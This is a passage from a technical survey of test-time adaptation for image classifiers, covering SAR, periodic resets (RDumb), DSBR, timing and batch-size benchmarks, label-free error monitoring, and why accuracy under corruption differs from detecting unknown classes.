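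Some images with low entropy also have large gradients and pass the filter. The second safeguard makes the model less sensitive to them by replacing the entropy $E(\theta)$ with its highest value near the current parameters,

$$E^{\text{SA}}(\theta) = \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} E(\theta + \epsilon) .$$

Minimising this quantity favours flat regions of the loss, where a wrong step of moderate size changes the predictions little. An exact maximum would be expensive, so SAR approximates it in two steps:

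1. It computes the gradient $g$ of the entropy and moves the parameters uphill by $\hat{\epsilon} = \rho\, g / \lVert g \rVert$, a step of length $\rho = 0.05$.
2. It computes the gradient again at this worse point, returns to the original parameters and uses the second gradient for the update.

SAR's third safeguard is to reset the model to its source parameters when a moving average of the entropy falls below a small threshold, because a collapsed model produces very low entropy.

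The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 in the three difficult settings.

| Network | Method | Sorted by class | Mixed corruptions | One image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | none | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| | Tent | 22.0% | 13.4% | 21.5% |
| | EATA | 31.6% | 38.1% | 36.5% |
| | SAR | 37.2% | 38.3% | 34.5% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | none | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
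| | Tent | 47.3% | 16.5% | 47.7% |
| | EATA | 49.9% | 55.7% | 46.6% |
| | SAR | 58.0% | 57.1% | 56.3% |

SAR had the best average accuracy in five of the six comparisons, although its lead over EATA on mixed corruptions was small. On the sorted stream, however, it reduced the ResNet's accuracy on elastic distortion from 18.7% to 7.1% and on snow from 40.4% to 23.9%.

The effect of each safeguard depended on the network. For the ResNet on sorted streams, the filter raised average accuracy from 24.6% to 31.7% and the sharpness-aware step raised it further to 37.0%, while the reset added nothing. For the transformer, the filter raised accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%, the sharpness-aware step to 54.5% and the reset to 58.2%. The transformer's gain from the reset came entirely from snow and frost, where accuracy roughly doubled.

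### A comparison with periodic resets

By 2023 several methods had mechanisms against collapse, but researchers had tested them on fairly short streams. The usual continual test on ImageNet-C joins the 15 corruptions into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues built a longer test in the RDumb study, called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images in each run. Every image has two corruptions, and the strength of one gradually falls as the other rises. They chose the strengths to keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 roughly constant at each of three difficulty levels, at about 34%, 17% or 2%, so a fall in an adapted model's accuracy can't be due to a harder stretch of the stream. Each level has nine runs, which combine three speeds of change with three orders of corruptions.

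RDumb updates the model with EATA's two filters but without EATA's penalty on changing important weights. It restores the source parameters after every 1,000 batches of 64 images, regardless of the model's state. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics alone | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
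| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without the penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA and EATA without its penalty both stayed above the source model on the shorter stream. On CCC, CoTTA fell below the source model at every difficulty level, and EATA without its penalty did so on the medium and hard streams. Press and colleagues call any fall below the source model a collapse, a broader meaning than predicting only one or a few classes. Of the seven earlier methods that learn from their predictions, only EATA stayed above the source model with a ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, EATA also fell below it, reaching 38.5% accuracy on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% for the source model and 50.2% for RDumb.

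A reset removes all the accumulated damage and lowers accuracy only briefly, because adaptation is fast. On the corruptions that Press and colleagues used for tuning, EATA without its penalty reached its highest accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy was not very sensitive to the reset interval, at 46.0%, 46.7% and 46.4% for resets every 500, 1,000 and 2,000 batches. EATA's penalty slows down useful adaptation as well as the harmful kind.

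These results show that the elaborate protections in CoTTA and EATA did no better overall than resetting the model at fixed intervals. RDumb also relies on EATA's filters, so the results don't show that resets are enough by themselves. The main comparisons leave out SAR, which already had its own reset. The test may also be somewhat unfavourable to CoTTA, because Press and colleagues describe it as restoring 0.1% of the weights at each step, a tenth of the share given in the CoTTA paper. RDumb had failures too, such as on the hard streams, where one transformer reached 9.3% accuracy without adaptation and only 8.0% with RDumb.

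*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes periodic resets because accuracy drops sharply after each one, which is a problem for a system that should perform consistently. A single fixed interval is also unlikely to suit every stream. For example, a car's model might reset in the middle of a tunnel, just when the car needs the adapted version.

### Changing the objective

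Later work has paid more attention to the entropy objective itself. Nielen and colleagues wanted to stop a class that the model already predicts too often from dominating the updates. Their method, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), divides each image's entropy by the estimated share of its predicted class:

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{H_i}{K\,\hat{P}(\hat{y}_i)} .$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $K$ the number of classes, $H_i$ the entropy of image $i$, and $\hat{P}(\hat{y}_i)$ a running estimate of how often the model predicts the class it assigned to image $i$. In the transfer to hospital 5, the model initially classified 85% of the tissue images as normal and 15% as tumorous. DSBR would weight each "normal" image by 0.59 and each "tumour" image by 3.33, which gives the two groups the same total weight. DSBR needs no filter, so it discards no data, which helps when images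 are scarce.

Across the pairs of hospitals, many of the models fell to chance accuracy with Tent, but none did with DSBR. Average accuracy, weighting each class equally, was 87.4% for the source ResNet-50, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with DSBR. Unlike most studies of adaptation, this one measured accuracy on separate images after adaptation had finished, which can reveal a late collapse that an average over the stream might hide.

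On ImageNet-C at severity 5, DSBR raised the accuracy of a group-normalised ResNet-50 from 31.4% to 49.7%, compared with 36.7% for SAR. That result required a slower running estimate of the predicted classes than the default, because a batch of 64 images contains few of the 1,000 classes. The choice mattered more on streams sorted by class, where accuracy was 38.2% with the default and 46.8% with the slower estimate. DSBR's weights thus depend on an accurate estimate of the predicted classes, which is hard to obtain on sorted streams.

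*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) aims to make the entropies on test images follow the same distribution as those on source data, instead of minimising them. If the test images have not shifted, the two distributions already agree, so the objective does not push the model to become more confident. It also penalises a model that labels everything "dog" with certainty, because that model's entropies are all near zero while those on source data vary. Matching entropies does not constrain which classes the model predicts, however, so it doesn't rule out every wrong solution.

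### Why an entropy filter is not a detector

EATA and SAR both compute a score for each image and compare it with a threshold, as a detector of unknown classes does, but Niu and colleagues designed these filters for a different purpose, to keep harmful gradients out of the updates. The EATA paper uses "out-of-distribution" for corrupted images of known classes, and its experiments measure how accurately the model classifies them.

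The filters also cannot reject an input. An image that fails the entropy test does not contribute to the gradient, but the model still assigns it a known class. In a network with batch normalisation, the image also contributes to the statistics used to classify the rest of the batch.

The threshold also does not separate known classes from unknown ones. A dog in dense fog may have high entropy, so the filter excludes it although "dog" is the right answer. If foxes are an unknown class and the model confidently mistakes one for a dog, the fox has low entropy and passes. EATA gives it a larger weight than an uncertain dog, and the update makes the model more confident in the mistake.

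EATA uses out-of-distribution detection once, before adaptation begins, to select the in-distribution images from which it estimates each parameter's importance. Niu and colleagues suggest selecting these images with existing detectors, such as the energy score. During adaptation, only the entropy filter determines whether the model's prediction for an image is certain enough to learn from.

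## When adaptation improves accuracy and when it does not

Papers on adaptation usually report average accuracy over several corruptions, measured on shuffled images with well-chosen settings and no time limit. Later studies changed these conditions and examined differences hidden by the averages. Every test input in these studies belongs to a known class, so they evaluate adaptation on its intended goal of accuracy under corruption.

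### The Pitfalls benchmark

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared Tent, SHOT, SAR and other methods under common conditions, varying the learning rate and the number of gradient steps per batch. On CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, Tent's accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 73.7% depending on these two settings. SHOT's ranged from 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, to 74.1%. At a learning rate of 0.005, taking five steps per batch instead of one lowered Tent's accuracy from 73.3% to 33.7%.

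An operator without labels has no direct way to find a good combination, and even labels for the current batch are not enough. Zhao and colleagues let each method take up to 50 steps on a batch, then used the true labels to keep the most accurate version of the model. Accuracy rose on the first few batches and then dropped quickly, because the best model for one batch was a poor starting point for later ones. For their main comparisons, they therefore used true labels to search for settings that worked over the whole stream. The resulting accuracy is higher than an operator without labels could expect.

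Accuracy after adaptation also depends on the starting model. Zhao and colleagues saved a ResNet-26 at several stages of training and adapted each version. Versions that were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate afterwards. Models whose training included heavily altered images resisted corruption better from the start, but adaptation improved their accuracy little. Zhao and colleagues describe such training as bad for adaptation, although these models, when fully trained, still had the highest accuracy after adapting.

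Adaptation helped less reliably on images without corruption. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the source model had an error of 12.8%. Recomputing the batch statistics raised the error to 19.0%, and Tent raised it to 17.9%. MEMO, which was reset after each image, reduced the source model's error to 10.8%, but no method did best on every dataset.

### Seventy-five conditions on CIFAR-10-C

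Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, looked for accuracy losses within a corruption benchmark. They tested a 28-layer Wide ResNet, trained only on clean images, on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, each with 10,000 images in batches of 200. They compared the fixed model with new batch statistics alone, with Tent, and with their own implementation of EATA, restarting every method for each combination. The table gives average accuracy.

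| Severity | Fixed model | New statistics alone | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 79.7% |

Averaged over all 75 conditions, Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points, and new statistics alone raised it by 12.2. Tent's average gain was 28.0 points on noise, 15.4 on blur, 8.4 on digital corruptions and 5.1 on weather. Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0% on impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest condition for the fixed model.

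Tent was less accurate than the fixed model in six conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and contrast, defocus blur and fog at severity 1. New statistics and EATA were less accurate in the same six conditions and in fog at severity 2. The fixed model already classified at least 90% of these images correctly. The losses were small compared with the gains. At the mildest brightness change, for example, Tent lost 1.1 points and new statistics lost 0.8. Adaptation is therefore worthwhile on this benchmark, where every severity is equally common, but a model used with a camera that mostly records clear or slightly bright scenes could lose a little accuracy by adapting all the time.

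Adaptation can lower accuracy both when the source model already does well and when it does poorly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, tested ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. New statistics raised average accuracy from 57.5% to 78.0%, but on JPEG compression they lowered it from 73.1% to 71.4%. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, found that accuracy also fell in a case where the source model was poor. On ImageNet-C images with defocus blur, new statistics lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.9% to 15.1%, although Tent raised it to 27.7%.

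Guha Majumdar and Saha caution against ranking the three methods, because the confidence intervals for their average gains overlap. The interval is 10.3 to 16.3 points for Tent and 9.4 to 15.1 for new statistics. However, these intervals are wide mostly because of differences between conditions, which affect all the methods alike. Tent led at every severity and in each of the four groups of corruptions, so a paired comparison might have shown a reliable advantage.

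EATA is the method that "becomes inactive" in the study's title. Its accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average, which suggests that its gradient steps did almost nothing. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's filtering of unreliable images. A more specific explanation is the threshold of the redundancy filter, for which they used 0.05, the value for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the running average of predictions is spread evenly over $K$ classes, the cosine similarity between it and any new prediction $p$ is

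$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}\,\lVert p \rVert} \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} .$$

For ten classes this is at least 0.32, so the filter would exclude every image once the average became even across the classes. The result is probably due more to this setting than to EATA itself.

They also ran a stream of 256 batches through six corruptions without resets and saw no collapse. This is reassuring only for short streams, since the collapses in the RDumb study occurred on much longer ones.

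### Batch size, class order and normalisation layers

Larger batches give less noisy normalisation statistics but fewer gradient steps for the same number of images. For 10,000 images, batches of 32 give 313 updates and batches of 512 give only 20. Guha Majumdar and Saha measured both effects on six corruptions at severities 3 and 5.

| Batch size | New statistics alone | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3% | 83.8% |
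| 128 | 83.4% | 85.1% |
| 512 | 83.6% | 84.8% |

Accuracy with new statistics increased with batch size in all 12 combinations, but Tent was most accurate at the middle size in seven of them. Tent's accuracy may have fallen at the largest size because larger batches meant fewer steps, but the experiment didn't vary steps and batch size separately.

The mixture of classes in a batch matters far more. Suppose one channel outputs 3 for dogs and 0 for cats and horses. In a balanced batch, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1.4, so dogs standardise to 1.4 and the other animals to −0.7. If a batch contains only dogs, the mean is 3 and a typical dog standardises to 0, so the layer removes the signal that distinguished dogs from the other animals.

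Zhao and colleagues measured this effect on clean CIFAR-10 images, using streams with very uneven class frequencies. The source model's error was 7.8%, compared with 77.8% for new batch statistics and 76.3% for Tent, even though the researchers used true labels to choose the settings. MEMO's error was a suspiciously low 0.1%. When a batch contains only one class, using labels to choose a version of the model can favor one that assigns that class to every image, so the figure may reflect the selection procedure more than the method.

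Adaptation can also reduce accuracy on corrupted images when neighbouring images in the stream tend to share a class. On one such CIFAR-10-C stream, the source model misclassified 44.3% of images, while Tent and SAR both misclassified 79.6%. SAR was at a disadvantage because the network used batch normalisation, which its designers advise against. Networks with group or layer normalisation avoid this problem, but Tent can still collapse on them.

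The same method can raise or lower accuracy on the same images, depending on the order in which they arrive. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs and tested it on PACS, a dataset that also contains art, cartoons and sketches. They adapted the model by using new batch statistics and averaging its predictions for each image and its mirror image. This worked well when the images arrived grouped by style or with the styles mixed together. When the images arrived one class at a time, accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unadapted model.

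The PORTAL controller uses a few labels from the stream to decide for each batch whether to use the unadapted model or an alternative. It reached 51.3% accuracy on the class-ordered stream, mostly by avoiding the harmful predictions. On CIFAR-10-C, where new statistics with mirror images worked almost everywhere, PORTAL was slightly less accurate than always using that method (79.3% against 79.7%) and needed about 612 labels. A controller like this is therefore most useful when the operator doesn't know what kind of stream to expect.

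### When predictions lose value with delay

The comparisons so far let a method finish adapting before the next batch arrives. Sreeram and colleagues built the Tempora benchmark to measure how methods perform when time is limited. They tested nine methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, using a ResNet-50, batches of 64 and a reset before each corruption. The unadapted network took 38.7 milliseconds per batch on their GPU, and they allowed it 39.9 milliseconds to cover small variations in timing.

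Tempora has three scores, each for a different kind of time limit:

- The discrete score is for a stream that doesn't wait. Batches arrive at fixed intervals, and one that the system has to skip counts as zero. The score is the share of batches processed multiplied by the accuracy on them.
- The continuous score is for an interactive system that processes every batch but whose predictions lose value with delay. If a batch arrives $d$ milliseconds later than it would without adaptation, its accuracy is multiplied by $1/(1 + d/(T - \lambda))$, where $\lambda$ is the allowance of 39.9 milliseconds and $T$ is the response time at which a prediction has lost half its value.
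- The amortised score is for a device with a fixed total budget for adaptation. Once the budget has run out, the model stops adapting and classifies the remaining images as it is.

Tent's gradient step adds about 57 milliseconds per batch. With $T$ at 50 milliseconds, the continuous score multiplies accuracy by $1/(1 + 57/10.1)$, or about 0.15, so Tent's accuracy of 42.9% becomes a score of 6.5%. Nearly all of the extra time comes after Tent has made its prediction, so it delays the next batch.

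The table gives the accuracy without a time limit and the scores under the strictest version of each limit. The strictest limits are a new batch every 39.9 milliseconds, a $T$ of 50 milliseconds, and a budget of one second for the 781 batches of a corruption. ETA is EATA without the penalty on changing important weights, SHOT-IM uses SHOT's information-maximisation loss without its pseudo-labels, and CMF is a newer gradient-based method.

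| Method | Milliseconds per batch | No time limit | Discrete | Continuous | Amortised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New statistics alone | 41.1 | 31.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9% | 16.6% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4% | 18.7% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 | 42.4% | 13.5% | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1% | 11.5% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
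| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1% | 7.8% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

Without a time limit, CMF was the most accurate method, but under the discrete score it processed only a quarter of the batches. The new statistics method processed 97% of them and scored nearly three times as high. ETA would have needed 75% accuracy on the batches it processed to match that score.

The amortised column reflects a more specific fault in how the models were frozen. Tent could adapt on only about 17 batches before the model was frozen, and its accuracy afterwards was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues explain that most gradient-based methods had updated their running statistics on too few batches for the values to settle, whereas SHOT-IM kept the statistics from training. Nado and colleagues found that a network can reuse one batch's statistics with little loss of accuracy, so a better freezing procedure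 would probably prevent most of the drop.

Sreeram and colleagues tested 16 versions of the three limits on each of the 15 corruptions, which gave 240 evaluations per method. Without a time limit, CMF had come first on ten corruptions and ETA on none. Under the limits, CMF came first in only 29 of the 240 evaluations and did worse than no adaptation in 79, while ETA came first in 103, mostly under moderate limits. When batches arrived every 159.6 milliseconds, the discrete ranking was nearly the same as the ranking without a limit, with a correlation of 0.97.

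The exact ranking depends on the hardware, and these results come from one random seed and the methods' default settings. The discrete score also assumes that the system cannot run a second, fixed model to classify the batches it would otherwise skip. With such a fallback, a slow method would lose much less accuracy.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

Vision transformers have no batch statistics to replace, so they don't get the early gains from that step. Tent's gradient steps can still help, although in the SAR experiments they lowered accuracy when the stream mixed several corruptions. In Tempora's evaluation of a vision transformer, NEO won 81 of 225 timed comparisons and none of the untimed ones. NEO re-centres the network's features and takes no gradient steps, so it adds almost no delay.

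CLIP is also difficult because its training set is very large, and pretraining on that scale removed the benefit of new statistics in some earlier networks. Bao and colleagues compared their method, Mint, with eight others on CLIP at severity 5. The table includes the two earlier methods that update the image encoder. The times are for 10,000 CIFAR-100-C images.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | Time |
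|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.0% | 35.8% | 39.6% | 21 s |
| CLIP with several text descriptions per class | 61.4% | 37.1% | 41.6% | – |
| CLIPArTT | 64.4% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 7 min 40 s |
| WATT-S | 67.1% | 41.9% | 43.9% | 50 min 20 s |
| Mint | 71.0% | 44.1% | 47.0% | 1 min 7 s |

On ImageNet-C, using several text descriptions for each class, without adaptation, was more accurate than four of the eight earlier methods, including CLIPArTT. A fair test of adaptation on CLIP should therefore use this stronger baseline. Mint is still 5.4 points more accurate than this baseline on ImageNet-C, and its lead is larger on CIFAR-10-C.

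Bao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves with batches of 20 images, but CLIPArTT and WATT-S generally need large batches. Mint depends less on batch size because it keeps running averages of the image features and gradients across batches. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy was 45.8% with single images and 47.1% with batches of 50. It also resets the encoder to its original weights after each batch, which limits the risk that accuracy will decline over many batches.

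### Noticing a decline without labels

Prediction entropy is an unreliable way to detect a failing model. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested DeYO, a method that combines entropy minimisation with a filter based on altered images. They ran it five times on zoom-blurred images, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The runs ended with entropies between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy was the second least accurate.

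Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed a statistical alarm that needs no labels from the test stream. It does need labelled images from the source data, 1,000 of them in their experiments. The alarm tracks the average error of the successive adapted models,

$$\bar{R}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k),$$

where $R_k(p_k)$ is the expected error of the model $p_k$ in use at step $k$ on the data arriving then. The alarm goes off when a lower bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the source model's error on source data, plus a tolerance of, for example, five percentage points.

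The lower bound comes from the model's uncertainty, which is one minus its largest class probability. The monitor flags an image when this uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Some flagged images are classified correctly, and some unflagged ones are wrong, so

$$\text{error} = \text{flagged} - \text{flagged but right} + \text{unflagged but wrong},$$

where each term is a share of all images. The monitor cannot observe the last two terms on the test stream. It therefore assumes that, on average over the stream, the share flagged but right is no larger than the same share on source data plus the share unflagged but wrong. The error is then at least the share of test images flagged minus the share of source images flagged but right.

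Suppose the monitor flags 5% of source images that the model gets right, and later flags 40% of the test stream. The error on the stream is then at least 35%. If the source error is at most 20% and the tolerance is five points, the alarm should go off, because 35% is above the 25% limit. In practice the monitor also subtracts a margin for sampling error, which delays the alarm until it has processed enough images.

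Adaptation changes the scale of a model's uncertainty, so a fixed threshold would soon become misleading. After each update, the monitor runs the adapted model on the labelled source images and chooses the threshold that best separates correct predictions from wrong ones. This also detects a collapsed model that is confidently wrong. Such a model misclassifies most of the source images too, so the best threshold flags nearly everything.

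The guarantee is that if the average error never exceeds the limit, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen value (20% in the experiments), however long the stream runs. This requires independent test data and the assumption about flagged images. An operator cannot check that assumption without labels from the stream, but Schirmer and colleagues found that it held in nearly all their tests of adapted models, apart from slight violations early in some streams. The monitor is not guaranteed to detect a decline, or to detect it quickly.

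The alarm was tested with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. With a vision transformer, it stayed silent on ordinary ImageNet images and went off within 25 steps on Gaussian noise at severity 5. When Tent was deliberately made to collapse with a very high learning rate, the alarm went off shortly after the error had passed the limit. The alarm worked less well for methods that adapt only the final classifier when it relied on uncertainty. Replacing uncertainty with the distance between an image's features and the nearest class prototype improved its performance for these methods.

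Because the monitor averages over the whole stream, it can be slow to detect a late failure. If a model has had an error of 20% for 10,000 batches and then gets everything wrong, its average error takes another 667 batches to reach 25%. An operator could restart the average at intervals, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. It compares the adapted model with the source model's performance on source data, so a severe corruption can trigger it even when adaptation is helping. To tell whether adaptation is the cause, the operator would have to compare the adapted and unadapted models on the same recent images. A small labelled sample from the stream would allow a more direct comparison than the label-free bound, whose assumption failed for the unadapted transformer at severity 5.

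### Inputs chosen to mislead

When a model adapts at test time, each image can change the normalisation statistics or parameters that the model uses for other people's images, whereas an image sent to a fixed classifier affects only its own prediction. Someone who controls enough of the stream could therefore choose images that push the model towards a particular mistake. Images that the model confidently misclassifies could pass an entropy filter and escape a monitor that relies on uncertainty. Resetting the model limits how long the damage lasts, but the same inputs can cause it again.

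## Why accuracy under corruption and detection of unknown classes are different objectives

In the experiments described so far, nearly every test image belonged to a known class, so a classifier could do well without rejecting any inputs. In use, a classifier may also receive images from unknown classes, such as a fox. Its accuracy on images of dogs in fog is little evidence of how it will handle the fox, because the two tasks minimise different quantities.

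### The two objectives as formulas

Let $P_{\text{known}}$ be the distribution of shifted inputs from known classes, such as dogs, cats and horses in fog, together with their true labels. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the class that a model assigns to input $x$. Adaptation for accuracy aims to minimise the classification risk,

$$R_{\text{class}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{known}}}\left[\hat{y}(x) \neq y\right].$$

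A detector works on a stream that also contains unknown classes. If a share $\alpha$ of the inputs come from unknown classes, the stream follows the mixture

$$P = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{known}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{unknown}}.$$

Gao and colleagues use this kind of mixture to describe open-set adaptation, with both parts corrupted. If the detector accepts an input when its score $s(x)$ is at least $\theta$, the detection risk is

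$$R_{\text{detect}} = (1-\alpha)\Pr_{P_{\text{known}}}\left[s(x) < \theta\right] + \alpha \Pr_{P_{\text{unknown}}}\left[s(x) \ge \theta\right].$$

The two terms are the known inputs it wrongly rejects and the unknown inputs it wrongly accepts.

The classification risk does not include $P_{\text{unknown}}$, so the model's output on an input from an unknown class, such as a fox, does not affect it. The detection risk includes neither the true label nor the predicted class, so confusions between known classes do not affect it or AUROC.

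Abstaining also never lowers the classification risk. If the model could answer "none of these", that answer would be wrong for every input from a known class and would count the same as any other mistake. If fog hides an animal so well that dog, cat and horse are equally likely, guessing one of them is still right a third of the time. Minimising the classification risk therefore always means guessing.

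Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine the two tasks by treating all unknown classes as one extra class, number $K+1$. Their risk for a classifier $h$ is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the average loss on known inputs, including those the classifier rejects, and $R^{\text{out}}$ is the average loss from accepting unknown ones. Closed-set adaptation corresponds to $\alpha = 0$.

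The share of unknown inputs, $\alpha$, can change which of two models has the lower risk. Suppose model A classifies 90% of known inputs correctly and accepts every unknown input, while model B classifies 80% of known inputs correctly and rejects 90% of unknown ones. With $\alpha = 0$, A has a risk of 10% and B has a risk of 20%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, A has a risk of 55% and B has a risk of 15%. A has the lower risk only when fewer than 10% of inputs are unknown.

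*OpenOOD v1.5* gives a different formal objective for detection, called "open space risk". When known and unknown inputs are weighted equally, this is the share of accepted inputs that are unknown. The unadapted CIFAR-10 model of Gao and colleagues had an FPR95 of 79.5%, so its open space risk is about 46% at the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs. However, a detector that accepts only 1% of known inputs and no unknown ones gets a perfect score of zero. The benchmark itself relies on AUROC and similar measures, which account for rejected known inputs.

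### Equal accuracy with different detection

Adaptation can leave accuracy unchanged and still ruin detection. In this example, two images from known classes and two from unknown classes have the scores in the "before" column, and the system rejects any image that scores below 0.58. Adaptation changes the scores to those in the next column but does not change any predicted class.

| | Before | After adaptation | Square root of "before" |
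|---|---|---|---|
| Known image 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Known image 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Unknown image 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Unknown image 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| AUROC | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Unknown images accepted at 0.58 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Before adaptation, the known image has the higher score in all four pairs of a known and an unknown image. Afterwards, it has the higher score in only two, because one unknown image now has the highest score. The threshold that rejected both unknown images before adaptation now accepts them. Accuracy does not change, since it depends only on which class the model ranks first for each known image. Entropy minimisation can produce such a change because its gradient increases the probability of the class ranked first, whether or not the image belongs to any known class.

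The last column shows a milder problem. Taking the square root raises every score but preserves their order, as any increasing function would. AUROC stays at 100% even though the old threshold now accepts every image, so reporting only AUROC can hide this failure. A threshold of 0.76 would restore perfect detection, but to find it an operator needs to know how known images score under the current conditions, and the stream has no labels to show which images are known.

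Real measurements show the same separation between accuracy and detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* tested 19 scores on one pretrained ResNet-50. The scores are computed after training, so the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.2% in every case. Across the scores, average AUROC ranged from 49.7% to 78.2% on the harder sets of unknown images and from 53.9% to 95.7% on the easier ones. An operator therefore could not have inferred from accuracy whether detection was close to chance or close to perfect.

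Detection performance also depends on which unknown classes appear. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) built two sets of 1,000 unknown classes each for ImageNet models, one far from the known classes in ImageNet's category hierarchy and the other close to them. AUROC was five to six points lower on the close set, although the classifier and its accuracy on known classes were the same.

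### What an unlabelled cluster can mean

Both objectives depend on information that the test stream lacks. Accuracy depends on the true class of each known input, and detection depends on whether an input belongs to a known class at all. Suppose a model trained on dogs, cats and horses starts receiving images whose features form a dense cluster some distance from all three classes. The images could be dogs in an unfamiliar kind of fog, or they could be foxes. The training data and the unlabelled features are identical in both cases.

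An adaptation method receives the same information in both cases, so it must respond the same way. If it moves the "dog" region to cover the cluster, it classifies the dogs correctly but labels the foxes as dogs. Flagging the cluster as unknown detects the foxes but rejects the dogs. Random choice doesn't solve the problem. If the method flags each image with probability $q$, it wrongly rejects a share $q$ of the dogs in the first case and wrongly accepts a share $1-q$ of the foxes in the second, and one of those shares is always at least a half.

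With more unlabelled images, we could describe the cluster more precisely, but without further information or assumptions we still could not tell whether it is a known class changed by fog or an unknown class. If the "cat" and "horse" clusters have moved in the same direction by the same distance, fog is a plausible explanation for the third cluster as well. A few labels would also help, as would features that respond to an animal's shape but not to the weather. Practical methods rely on assumptions of this kind, and the argument does not show that these assumptions usually fail.

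Measurements suggest that corrupted images of known classes are difficult to separate from those of unknown classes. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used several common scores to sort corrupted images into these two groups. For the two threshold rules in the table, they tried every possible threshold and kept the one that turned out to be most accurate, which a deployed system could not do.

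| Known classes | Entropy, best threshold | Energy, best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 67.1% | 65.4% |

Even with this advantage, each score put between a quarter and two fifths of the images in the wrong group. These figures cover only two scores and particular networks, so other detectors might do better. But a method that first sorts the stream by entropy or energy, then adapts to one group and rejects the other, will apply many of its updates to the wrong images.

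### Formal limits on detection

Fang and colleagues used learning theory to make parts of this argument precise. They studied a learner that receives only labelled examples of known classes. They call detection learnable if the learner's expected risk approaches the lowest risk achievable within its family of classifiers as the number of examples grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every combination of known and unknown distributions under consideration.

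They proved that a necessary condition for this is

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Here $\inf_h$ denotes the lowest value that any classifier in the family can reach or approach. In words, the best compromise must be as good as doing each task separately with a different classifier.

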